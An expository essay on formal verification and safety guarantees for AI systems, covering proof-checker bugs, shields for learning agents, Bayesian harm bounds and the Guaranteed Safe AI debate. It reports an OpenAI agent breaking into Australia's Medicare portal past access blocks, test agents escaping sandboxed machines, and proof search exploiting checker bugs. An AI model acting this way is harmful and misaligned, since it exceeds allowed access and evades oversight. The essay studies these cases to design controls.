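For Lean, Kleppmann was too optimistic when he wrote in December 2025 that a small, verified checker makes it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof accepted. The July 2026 release notes of Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any theorem accepted, including false ones. Checking a proof with comparator, as Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may come from a dishonest source, avoided the problem.

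In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account of another bug, discovered a few days later. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It had no missing steps and Lean accepted it, but it depended on an error in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers published a fix an hour after his report.

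A proof can also bypass part of the kernel's checking. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny fake proof of the theorem. Lean lets users settle a calculation by running compiled code instead of having the kernel work through it. For one text-handling function, the compiled code returned non-empty text where the logical definition gave empty text. This implies that the two texts are equal, and any statement follows from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and the list for the fake proof includes an extra axiom that the compiler is correct. The 13-million-line proof doesn't use that axiom.

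Bugs like these matter more when an AI writes the proofs. A human mathematician's mistakes are unlikely to coincide with a bug in the kernel. But a system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something may find the bug before it finds a real proof, especially if the theorem is false. One defence is to run the proof through a second kernel that other people wrote, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem. The two kernels could still share a flaw, but this is much less likely than a flaw in one. When developers fix a kernel bug, they can also recheck old proofs automatically.

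### Tasks that have a checker

A problem suits this method if someone can state precisely what counts as a correct answer, and a program can confirm a correct answer with a reasonable amount of computation. Every problem in NP, such as 3-SAT, qualifies. Showing that a 3-SAT formula has no solution is harder, and the shortest proof may be too long to write down.

Some answers need additional evidence. Suppose a model states that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. It is easy to check that 18 divides both, but not that no larger number does. The model can prove this by adding two whole numbers, 4 and −5:

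$$4\cdot 252-5\cdot 198=18$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger. If the model had answered 9, no pair of whole numbers would work, because the left side is always a multiple of 18.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum used this problem to test what they call *self-proving models*. Such a model is trained to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. In one training method, the model imitates records of successful exchanges with the verifier. In another, it generates its own exchanges and learns from those the verifier accepts.

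The definition combines the two kinds of guarantee. The statistical requirement is that the model convinces the verifier with high probability on inputs from some distribution *D*. The verifier must also be sound for every input and against every model. If the distribution shifts, the model may fail more often to prove its answers, but the verifier is no more likely to accept a wrong answer.

The verifier can use random numbers, which leaves a small chance of error. For example, suppose it has to check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, two tables of numbers with 1,000 rows and columns each. It picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. Twenty independent checks catch a wrong product more than 99.9999 percent of the time and take about 60 million multiplications. The standard method needs a billion.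 As in randomized smoothing, an adversary can't increase the remaining chance of error by choosing the inputs.

The proposer also needs time to retry. Software developers have that time because they can finish the proof before anyone runs the program, but an aircraft's brakes must respond too quickly for a model to make a hundred attempts.

Many tasks, such as summarising a meeting or labelling a photograph, lack a precise definition of a correct answer. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose requirements engineers can specify, and a user interface to the car's seat, because there is no formula for a good seat. It is harder still to specify which actions cause harm in the world. A checker can cover only part of such tasks. For example, a proof can establish that an e-mail program written by an agent never crashes on a message under 64 MB, but if the agent then tidies someone's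 inbox, no proof assistant can establish that the owner didn't want the messages it deletes.

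## Safety shields for learned agents

An agent that tidies an inbox makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and a guarantee about one decision doesn't automatically extend to the whole series. Suppose each step has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one serious mistake in 1,000 steps is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

Bringing this down to 1 percent requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step, which takes roughly a hundred times as much testing to confirm. KnowNo avoids the problem by calibrating on whole tasks. Hard guarantees also avoid it, because they rule out failure at every step, however many steps there are.

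An agent's actions also change which inputs it receives next. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of human drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. While it is near the middle, it makes one error in 1,000 steps. After its first error it is at the edge of the lane, where it has no examples, and in the worst case every later step is an error too. A drive of 1,000 steps then contains about 368 errors on average, compared with the one error expected from a test on recorded human drives.

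Some errors are also permanent. The spam filter that makes at most 21 mistakes is useful because the user can recover a lost message, but a surgical robot can't learn by trial and error. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every behaviour to find out what works. The proofs assume that no mistake does lasting damage, or that someone resets the environment after each attempt.

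### Solving the game in advance

*Shielding* puts a filter between a learned agent and its environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed it for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Engineers build the shield before the agent takes its first action:

1. They write a safety rule, which states that something bad never happens. An example is "the water tank never overflows".
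2. They describe the environment with a coarse model that has finitely many states. The model must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more.
3. A program treats the problem as a game in which the environment tries to break the rule. It deletes every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a deleted one, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. From any remaining state, it is possible to stay safe forever.
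4. While the agent runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. In the second version, the shield has to stay on after training because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions.

### A robot that always gets back to its charger

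Suppose a robot has *b* units of battery and is *d* steps from its charger. Each time step uses one unit of battery, even if the robot stands still, and changes the distance by at most one. The robot is stranded if its battery is empty anywhere except at the charger.

The program first deletes the stranded states, where *b* = 0 and *d* is at least 1. With one unit of battery at distance 2 or more, every possible step leads to a stranded state, so those states go next. Then it deletes the states with two units at distance 3 or more, and so on. The states that remain are those where *b* is at least *d*. If *b′* and *d′* are the values after a move, the shield's rule is therefore

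$$\text{allow the move only if } b'\ge d'$$

A robot that has 10 units of charge and is 6 steps from its charger may take two more steps away, which leaves it with 8 units at 8 steps. The shield then blocks every action except a step toward the charger.

We can prove by induction that the robot never gets stranded. It starts at the charger, where *d* = 0, so *b* ≥ *d*. If *b* ≥ *d* holds at some later point, the robot always has an allowed move. At the charger, it can recharge. Away from the charger, it can step towards it, which lowers both numbers by one and so keeps *b* ≥ *d*. The shield only allows moves that keep *b* ≥ *d*, so the inequality still holds whichever allowed move the agent picks. It therefore holds at every step, and the robot always has enough battery to get back.

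The shield provides a hard guarantee that holds for any agent, so a badly trained agent, or one that moves at random, is as safe as a good one. But the shield doesn't ensure that any work gets done, since a robot that never leaves its charger is also safe.

The induction fails if the sensor reads the distance as one less than it is, because the rule then ensures only that *b* ≥ *d* − 1. For example, when the robot has 9 units and is 8 steps away, the sensor reads 7. A step away from the charger would leave 8 units and a reading of 8, so the shield allows it. After that step the true distance is 9, so the battery runs out one step short of the charger even if the robot goes straight back.

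If engineers know that the distance sensor is never off by more than one step, they can repair the proof by keeping one unit of battery in reserve and sending the robot back whenever no other move passes the check. With a 20-unit battery, this shortens the robot's range from 10 steps to 9. But if a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, there may be no proven limit on its error, and then no reserve can restore the hard guarantee.

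The model can also be wrong. A step on thick carpet might use two units, or someone might close a door. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule can be broken only after the environment has done something the model excludes. In their construction, such an event counts as a win for the agent, so the shield allows every action from then on. It would make more sense for a real robot to stop and raise an alarm.

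### Experiments with shields

One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch. The game has 602 states. In its solution, the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit that nobody wrote into the rules. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100.

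They also tested shields on robots in small grids, a simulated car and the video game Seaquest. Computing the shield took at most two seconds for the tank, the grids and the car. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield made the agent's submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score.

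The agent in Seaquest received only the images on the screen, while the shield received its inputs directly from the simulator's internal state. This removes the sensor problem, but a real submarine has no simulator state to read. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of their method. They argue that this need is unavoidable, because without a model there is no way to know which actions are unsafe in which state.

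The number of states is another obstacle. Ten quantities with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, so a shield for a larger system has to leave out most of the detail or give up some certainty. Much recent work gives up some certainty, limiting the risk of accidents instead of ruling them out.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers software that calculates the risk of every action in every state. In one test, an agent crosses a slippery grid next to lava. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent still had a few accidents. An agent without a shield earned reasonable rewards but kept having accidents throughout training. In another test, an opponent chases the agent. The shield assumes a worst-case opponent and allows no risk, which leaves the agent free to concentrate on its task.

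A threshold on each action doesn't limit the total risk, since many small risks can add up. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) deals with this by giving the agent a risk budget. The method scales better because it doesn't need a model of the environment and instead uses a *critic*, a learned estimate of the harm that will follow from an action. The paper proves a limit on the expected harm during training, but that limit depends on how accurate the critic is.

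### Rules for software agents

Agents built on language models act mostly through software, by opening web pages, running programs and sending messages. Nobody has a model of everything that can follow from these actions, but some rules concern only the request itself and need hardly any model.

One example is a rule that an agent may contact only the hosts (named computers on a network) on a fixed list. To enforce it, the operator runs the agent on a machine whose only outside connection is a small separate program. That program compares the host in each request with the list and drops any request that doesn't match. The check works the same way however capable the model is and whatever someone has persuaded it to do, because the model has no part in the decision.

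Rules that depend on past actions work like the battery example. To keep an agent's spending within $100 a day, the payment software allows a payment only if it would keep the day's total at or below $100, and the same kind of induction proves that the limit holds. A rule can also make an action reversible, for example by letting the agent delete a file only after the software has saved a copy.

A filter that checks only the command can't enforce "do no harm," because the same command can delete an unwanted file or the only copy of a thesis. It would also need a world model to predict the consequences and a definition of harm to judge them.

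Even the host list works only if all of the agent's traffic passes through the filter, the agent cannot change the filter, and no listed host forwards requests to other hosts. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the company's test agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in June 2026 shows how much such rules can do. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the most serious case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

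OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance. It sent instructions through the part of the site where anyone can request reports without logging in, and the server ran them. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or deleted anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks.

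A list of allowed hosts might not have stopped the agent. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes the portal as public-facing, with non-sensitive statistics that include spending data. The agent was supposed to research such data, so anyone drawing up a list for this task might well have included the portal, and the agent would then have broken into a host it was allowed to visit.

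Other rules might have done better:

| Rule | What the filter has to check | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Nothing, if the isolation holds | Prevents the breach, but the agent needs a stored copy of the statistics |
| Listed hosts only | The host in each request | Prevents the breach only if the portal is off the list |
| Only standard queries, such as a choice of service and year | The full content of each request | Prevents the breach if the attack needed anything else |
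| Stop and ask a person after a refusal | Each server's replies | Probably stops the agent early, if the refusals were recognisable |
| No unauthorised access | What the owner of the server intended | Impossible to enforce in general |

The third and fourth rows are partly guesswork because the exact requests aren't public. The fourth rule would also interrupt a lot of harmless research, because websites often block automated visitors. The last rule is the one people care about, but a filter can't enforce it by waiting for the server to reject a request, because in this case the server carried out the instructions.

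Reviewing the agent's actions afterwards was no substitute for a filter. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told the Australian agency on 10 September. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

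### An agent that assumes the worst

When nobody can write the rule down, an agent can ask someone who knows what to do. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a *mentor*, either a person or a program known to be safe. The agent has a large set of world models, each a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions, and it updates their probabilities as it observes more.

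A number β sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then picks the plan with the best worst case among them. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent, and β is 95 percent. The agent considers the first three. One plan earns a reward of 0.9 in the first two models and 0 in the others, and a second plan earns 0.5 in all of them. An ordinary agent would choose the first plan, which earns 0.81 on average, but the pessimistic agent chooses the second because the first earns 0 in the third model.

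The agent decides whether to ask the mentor by sampling one world model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, then calculating how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor decide if the mentor's result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove three things about this agent:

- In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor.
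- The probability that it asks the mentor approaches zero.
- Take any event, up to some chosen level of complexity, that has never happened. If β is high enough, then with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like, the agent never causes that event for the first time, over its whole lifetime.

The third result is attractive because the designers don't have to describe the event. The set of world models includes a near-copy of the true one, in which reward is zero forever after the event. The two models make the same predictions until the event happens, so no earlier observation can rule out the copy. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking the copy into account and avoids the event.

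Both results again depend on realizability, which is a strong assumption: the true environment must be among the agent's world models, and the mentor's true policy must be among its models of the mentor. A large enough set of models can make this plausible, such as all environments that a computer program can describe in a certain sense, but then nobody can do the calculation in practice, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge. The mentor may also cause the event, after which the guarantee no longer protects against it. The second result concerns only the limit. If the chance of a question at step *t* were 1/*t*, it would approach zero, but the agent would never permanently stop asking.

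### How often an agent has to ask

Plaut and colleagues do give rates. At each step *t*, their agent receives an input *x_t* and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows the right action. Let μ_t be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if there has been none before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these numbers, and the agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the mentor:

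$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{mentor's action})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{agent's action})$$

The first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero, there are always cases where the agent's regret approaches 1. In these cases, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof uses inputs between 0 and 1, divided into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and asking in one section reveals nothing about the rest. Take a million steps and 10,000 sections, where the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It guesses there, and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of getting through all of them is roughly

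$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}\approx 0.00001$$

No single mistake was very dangerous, but there were far too many of them.

The second theorem is positive and needs two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are somewhat random, but if an adversary picks them exactly, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The second assumption, *local generalization*, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two inputs are a distance *r* apart, taking the mentor's action for one when faced with the other adds at most *L* · *r* to the risk, where *L* is a constant.

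The algorithm mostly follows whichever policies in the class have agreed best with the mentor so far. It asks at random now and then, and also whenever the current input is far from every input where the mentor is known to have taken the action it is about to take. The first part keeps the number of wrong actions small, and the second keeps each of them cheap. For inputs described by a single number and a million steps, the formulas give on the order of 100 wrong actions with an added risk of 1 in 10,000 each, for a total of about 1 percent. (This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.)

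For inputs described by *n* numbers, the limit on regret shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the limit on the number of questions grows like *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Again without constants and logarithms, this means:

| Numbers per input | Questions in a million steps | Longer run needed to halve the regret | Longer run needed to halve the share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
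| 1 | 100,000 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 250,000 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 10 | 720,000 | 2 million times | 4 trillion times |

These are upper limits, and the algorithm may do better in practice. But ten numbers is a very short description of a situation, and a guarantee that lets the agent ask on 72 percent of steps doesn't ensure much independence. If the class of policies is finite, a learner like the one that predicted fights in the bar would take no wrong actions, but it might have to ask almost as many questions as there are policies.

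The agent's safety depends on its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no mentor for it is nearly always safe. Cohen and Hutter argue that a person who would never cause a disaster by accident might still fail to recognise one in an agent's complicated plan. It is therefore safer for the mentor to choose an action than to approve one the agent proposes.

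The comparison with the mentor also has a gap, because Plaut and colleagues compare the two on the inputs that the agent encounters, not the ones the mentor would have encountered. Suppose the robot has 8 units of battery at distance 8 and wastes a step by standing still. Nothing bad happens at that step, and from then on the mentor couldn't get the robot back either, so the agent's regret is zero even though its mistake stranded the robot. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent can avoid such traps with few questions when it has only one attempt. A shield avoids them because the program has already computed which states are lost, but unlike their agent, the shield needs a model of the environment.

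## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and its critics

The shield that keeps a robot from getting stranded works because engineers wrote down how the battery drains and which states count as failures. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach to AI systems that could do serious damage in the wider world. Their group of seventeen includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for such systems. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut failures to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

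### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal combines a *world model*, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable effects on the world, and a *verifier*. The verifier must produce evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The system can remain a black box because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

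In symbols, let π be the system's policy and *m* the world model. The specification assigns them a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt, and the verifier computes a range *V* for this number. If the permitted risk is one in a million, the verifier accepts the system only when

$$V(\pi,m)\subseteq[\,0.999999,\;1\,]$$

The model doesn't have to predict everything exactly. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a whole set of behaviours, and a verifier that checks the specification against each of them. Such a model might assume only that pedestrians never move faster than 13 metres per second, which is true of everyone, without predicting where they are going. But a car that needs two seconds to stop would then have to avoid anyone within 26 metres, so it would hardly move in a city.

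Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
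| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed: the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
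| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input in infinite time |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

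Dalrymple and colleagues count verifiers from Level 8 upwards as strong. Only Levels 9 and 10 can provide a hard guarantee, and only if the proved limit is zero. A limit above zero is a statistical guarantee, and Level 8's partial coverage provides a statistical guarantee at best. Levels 6 and 7 guarantee nothing after any finite time, and Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. Claude's no-crash proofs reach Level 9 with a Level 3 specification. They don't reach Level 10 because nobody could read 180 million lines.

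Even a Level 10 proof holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. A system that makes one decision per second makes about 31.5 million in a year, so 99 percent assurance for the year requires an ε of about 3 in 10 billion. To confirm that by observation, one copy of the system would have to run for about 300 years without a discrepancy between the model and the world. Unless engineers have some other reason to trust the model, a hard guarantee about the model therefore provides at best a statistical guarantee about the world.

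### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already taken a stronger position in *Provably safe systems*, calling proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. In their plan, software carries a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware won't run anything without one. A data centre's processors would reject uncertified AI programs, and a DNA synthesis machine wouldn't operate without a proof of safety. AI could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

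Proponents expect that most of the deployed code would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems would then extract these and rewrite them as ordinary programs. Researchers have extracted such algorithms, as tables, from small arithmetic networks, but nobody has done so for a leading language model.

Tegmark and Omohundro also correctly predicted that AI would soon write proofs much faster than people. Their argument that there is no alternative is weaker. It starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently capable attacker may find a way to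 do so.

If no safety proof exists for a fully specified finite machine, then a violation is possible, because checking every state would either reveal a violation or prove there is none. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that an attack exists. The inference also fails when the axioms are incomplete. If they omit how viruses enter cells, the statement "this DNA sequence can't cause an infection" may have no proof even though the sequence is harmless.

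### A Bayesian limit on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a verifier for the case where nobody knows which world model is right. Each time an agent proposes an action, the verifier computes an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a limit. It uses a bound because the true probability depends on the correct world model.

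They compare this to a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data, and one of whom is right. A majority vote can fail because the member who is right may be in the minority, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is never lower than the right member's. However, some members are much less credible than others, and a verifier that took all of their estimates into account would block everything.

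Each theory *i* therefore starts with a prior weight *P*(*i*), and the observations *Z* raise or lower it by Bayes' rule. Let *i*\* be the true theory, and let *W* be 1 divided by its current weight. If *P_i*(*z*) is the probability that theory *i* gives to an observation *z*, then the expected value of *W* after one observation is

$$\sum_z P_{i^*}(z)\,\frac{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(z)}{P(i^*)\,P_{i^*}(z)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{P(i^*)}$$

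because *P_i*\*(*z*) cancels and what remains of the numerator adds up to at most 1. So *W* doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody expects to increase. The chance that such a price ever multiplies by 20 is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise buying the share would be profitable on average. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(i^*\mid Z_{1:t})\ \ge\ \delta\,P(i^*)\quad\text{at every time } t$$

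The verifier then ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ*P*(*i*\*), the true theory always stays on the list, because its weight exceeds α and the combined weight is at most 1. Therefore, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr[\text{harm}\mid i^*]\ \le\ \max_{i\ \text{kept}}\ \Pr[\text{harm}\mid i]$$

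Suppose there are 100 theories with equal prior weights, and δ is 5 percent. Then α has to be below 0.0005, say 0.0004. After some observations, three theories are left with any real weight:

| Theory | Weight | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 2% |
| C | 0.09% | 60% |

The weighted average risk is about 0.3 percent, so a verifier that used the average and a limit of 1 percent would allow the action. The cautious verifier keeps theory C, because 0.0009 is more than 0.0004, and blocks the action. If C is true, the action that the first verifier allowed has a 60 percent chance of causing harm.

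This guarantee is statistical, but it is unusually strong because the data don't have to be i.i.d. and the failure probability δ covers the whole run and every possible action. A simpler bound exists for i.i.d. data, but it holds only after some unknown number of observations. The guarantee limits the risk of each action separately, so the risks of many actions still add up.

The guarantee again requires realizability, meaning that the true theory must have a positive prior weight. Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so a theory that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence, and no positive α is then small enough. Designers can make realizability more plausible by including more theories, but then each gets less weight. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, α has to be below about 10⁻³⁰². The verifier then keeps almost every theory that the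 data haven't practically ruled out. Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, so designers would have to assume a minimum when they choose α.

More data won't always make the verifier less cautious. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it can't rule out a theory that is wrong only about an untried action, so it may keep blocking that action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations by a mentor could help limit it.

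Their experiment shows how severe it can be. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn a reward, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories about what is on the list. With equal prior weights and δ at 5 percent, the guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the verifier rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. In between, the method did about as well as using the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. At large values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of the actions that matter most, those with a true 50 percent chance of an explosion.

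The rewards in this game define harm precisely. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues don't require developers to define harm, but they do need data about it, and they leave the source of that data to future work. The records could also be wrong. A theory of when harm happens and a theory of when someone records it make the same predictions until the recording fails, so an agent could look safe by tampering with the records. The cautious verifier keeps both theories until then, so it can block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

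### The argument over world models

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that the three-part proposal leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because people who don't trust the AI system now have to trust the world model and the specification. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, isn't against formal verification but would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. Other critics add that nobody has a set of rules for biology or society as good as engineers' models of circuits and aircraft.

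Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then becomes weaker, as it should. Second, any other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. Third, an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if that is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too.

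The reply about explicit assumptions is the best of these, and it is close to what Hatfield-Dodds wants. The last reply fails because a verifier needs a model that covers the effects of every action it approves, while an attacker needs one that is good enough for only one plan. An accurate model inside a neural network may also be impossible to audit.

DNA synthesis is the clearest test of the disagreement. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems that design molecules to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Defenders answer that a synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that a biosafety board hasn't approved. This is feasible because comparing a sequence with a list requires no knowledge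 of biology. But it is a different specification from the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023, and it would block new medicines until the board approved them.

The same gap exists in software. A proof that an agent won't damage anyone else's computers requires a model of those computers, including flaws their owners haven't found, while a proof that a program won't crash does not. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal through such a flaw.

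### The argument over specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues include a causal definition of harm, which they call a starting point. Each outcome has a *utility*, a score between 0 and 1 for how good it is, and each situation has a default utility. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a doctor's treatment leaves a patient at 0.4 when another would have led to 0.7. The doctor has harmed the patient if the default is 0.6, but not if it is 0.3. The definition doesn't specify the default or the scores, and people disagree about both.

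They also acknowledge that a rough substitute for harm can fail once a powerful system optimises against it. The system searches for actions that satisfy the specification as written, and some of those may be harmful in ways that nobody considered when writing it. A specification for a very capable planner may therefore need to be more accurate than one for a simple controller.

Specifying the behaviour of the whole system can avoid the need to define a difficult concept. For example, "the car never hits anyone" is a condition on positions and speeds, not on pixels. The proof still needs a world model that links the camera's images to the people in the street. In other cases, nobody has found a way to avoid the definition. Defenders accept that ordinary conversation is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, so the proposal cannot cover chatbots, which is a large concession given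 how many people use them.

### Whether capable attackers make proof necessary

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even small language models are far too large to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues largely avoid this problem by checking a model's outputs instead of its weights, but this limits the approach to outputs such as programs or flight paths.

Tegmark and Omohundro would replace deployed networks with verified software. Hatfield-Dodds expects this to be uncompetitive wherever machine learning works best. Leaving agents out of the plan wouldn't help much either. If a company released a tool that only answered questions, any user could turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for the best next action and carry that action out.

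Supporters mainly answer that capable adversaries make proofs of safety necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro write that if a system has no such proof, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit its weaknesses. This is a strong reason to verify software that attackers can reach, where both the specification and the model exist, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a specification for manipulation or a model of a society.

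### ARIA's programme changes direction

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, originally led the programme. The plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as balancing power grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, a verifier that checks the AI's outputs.

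In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to train specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the skills the programme needed anyway. Events in 2026 supported this judgement, as projects led by Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the companies' own models to produce the proofs for 123 open-source libraries and for Signal's code.

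Nora Ammann, another of the proposal's authors, has since taken over as director. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

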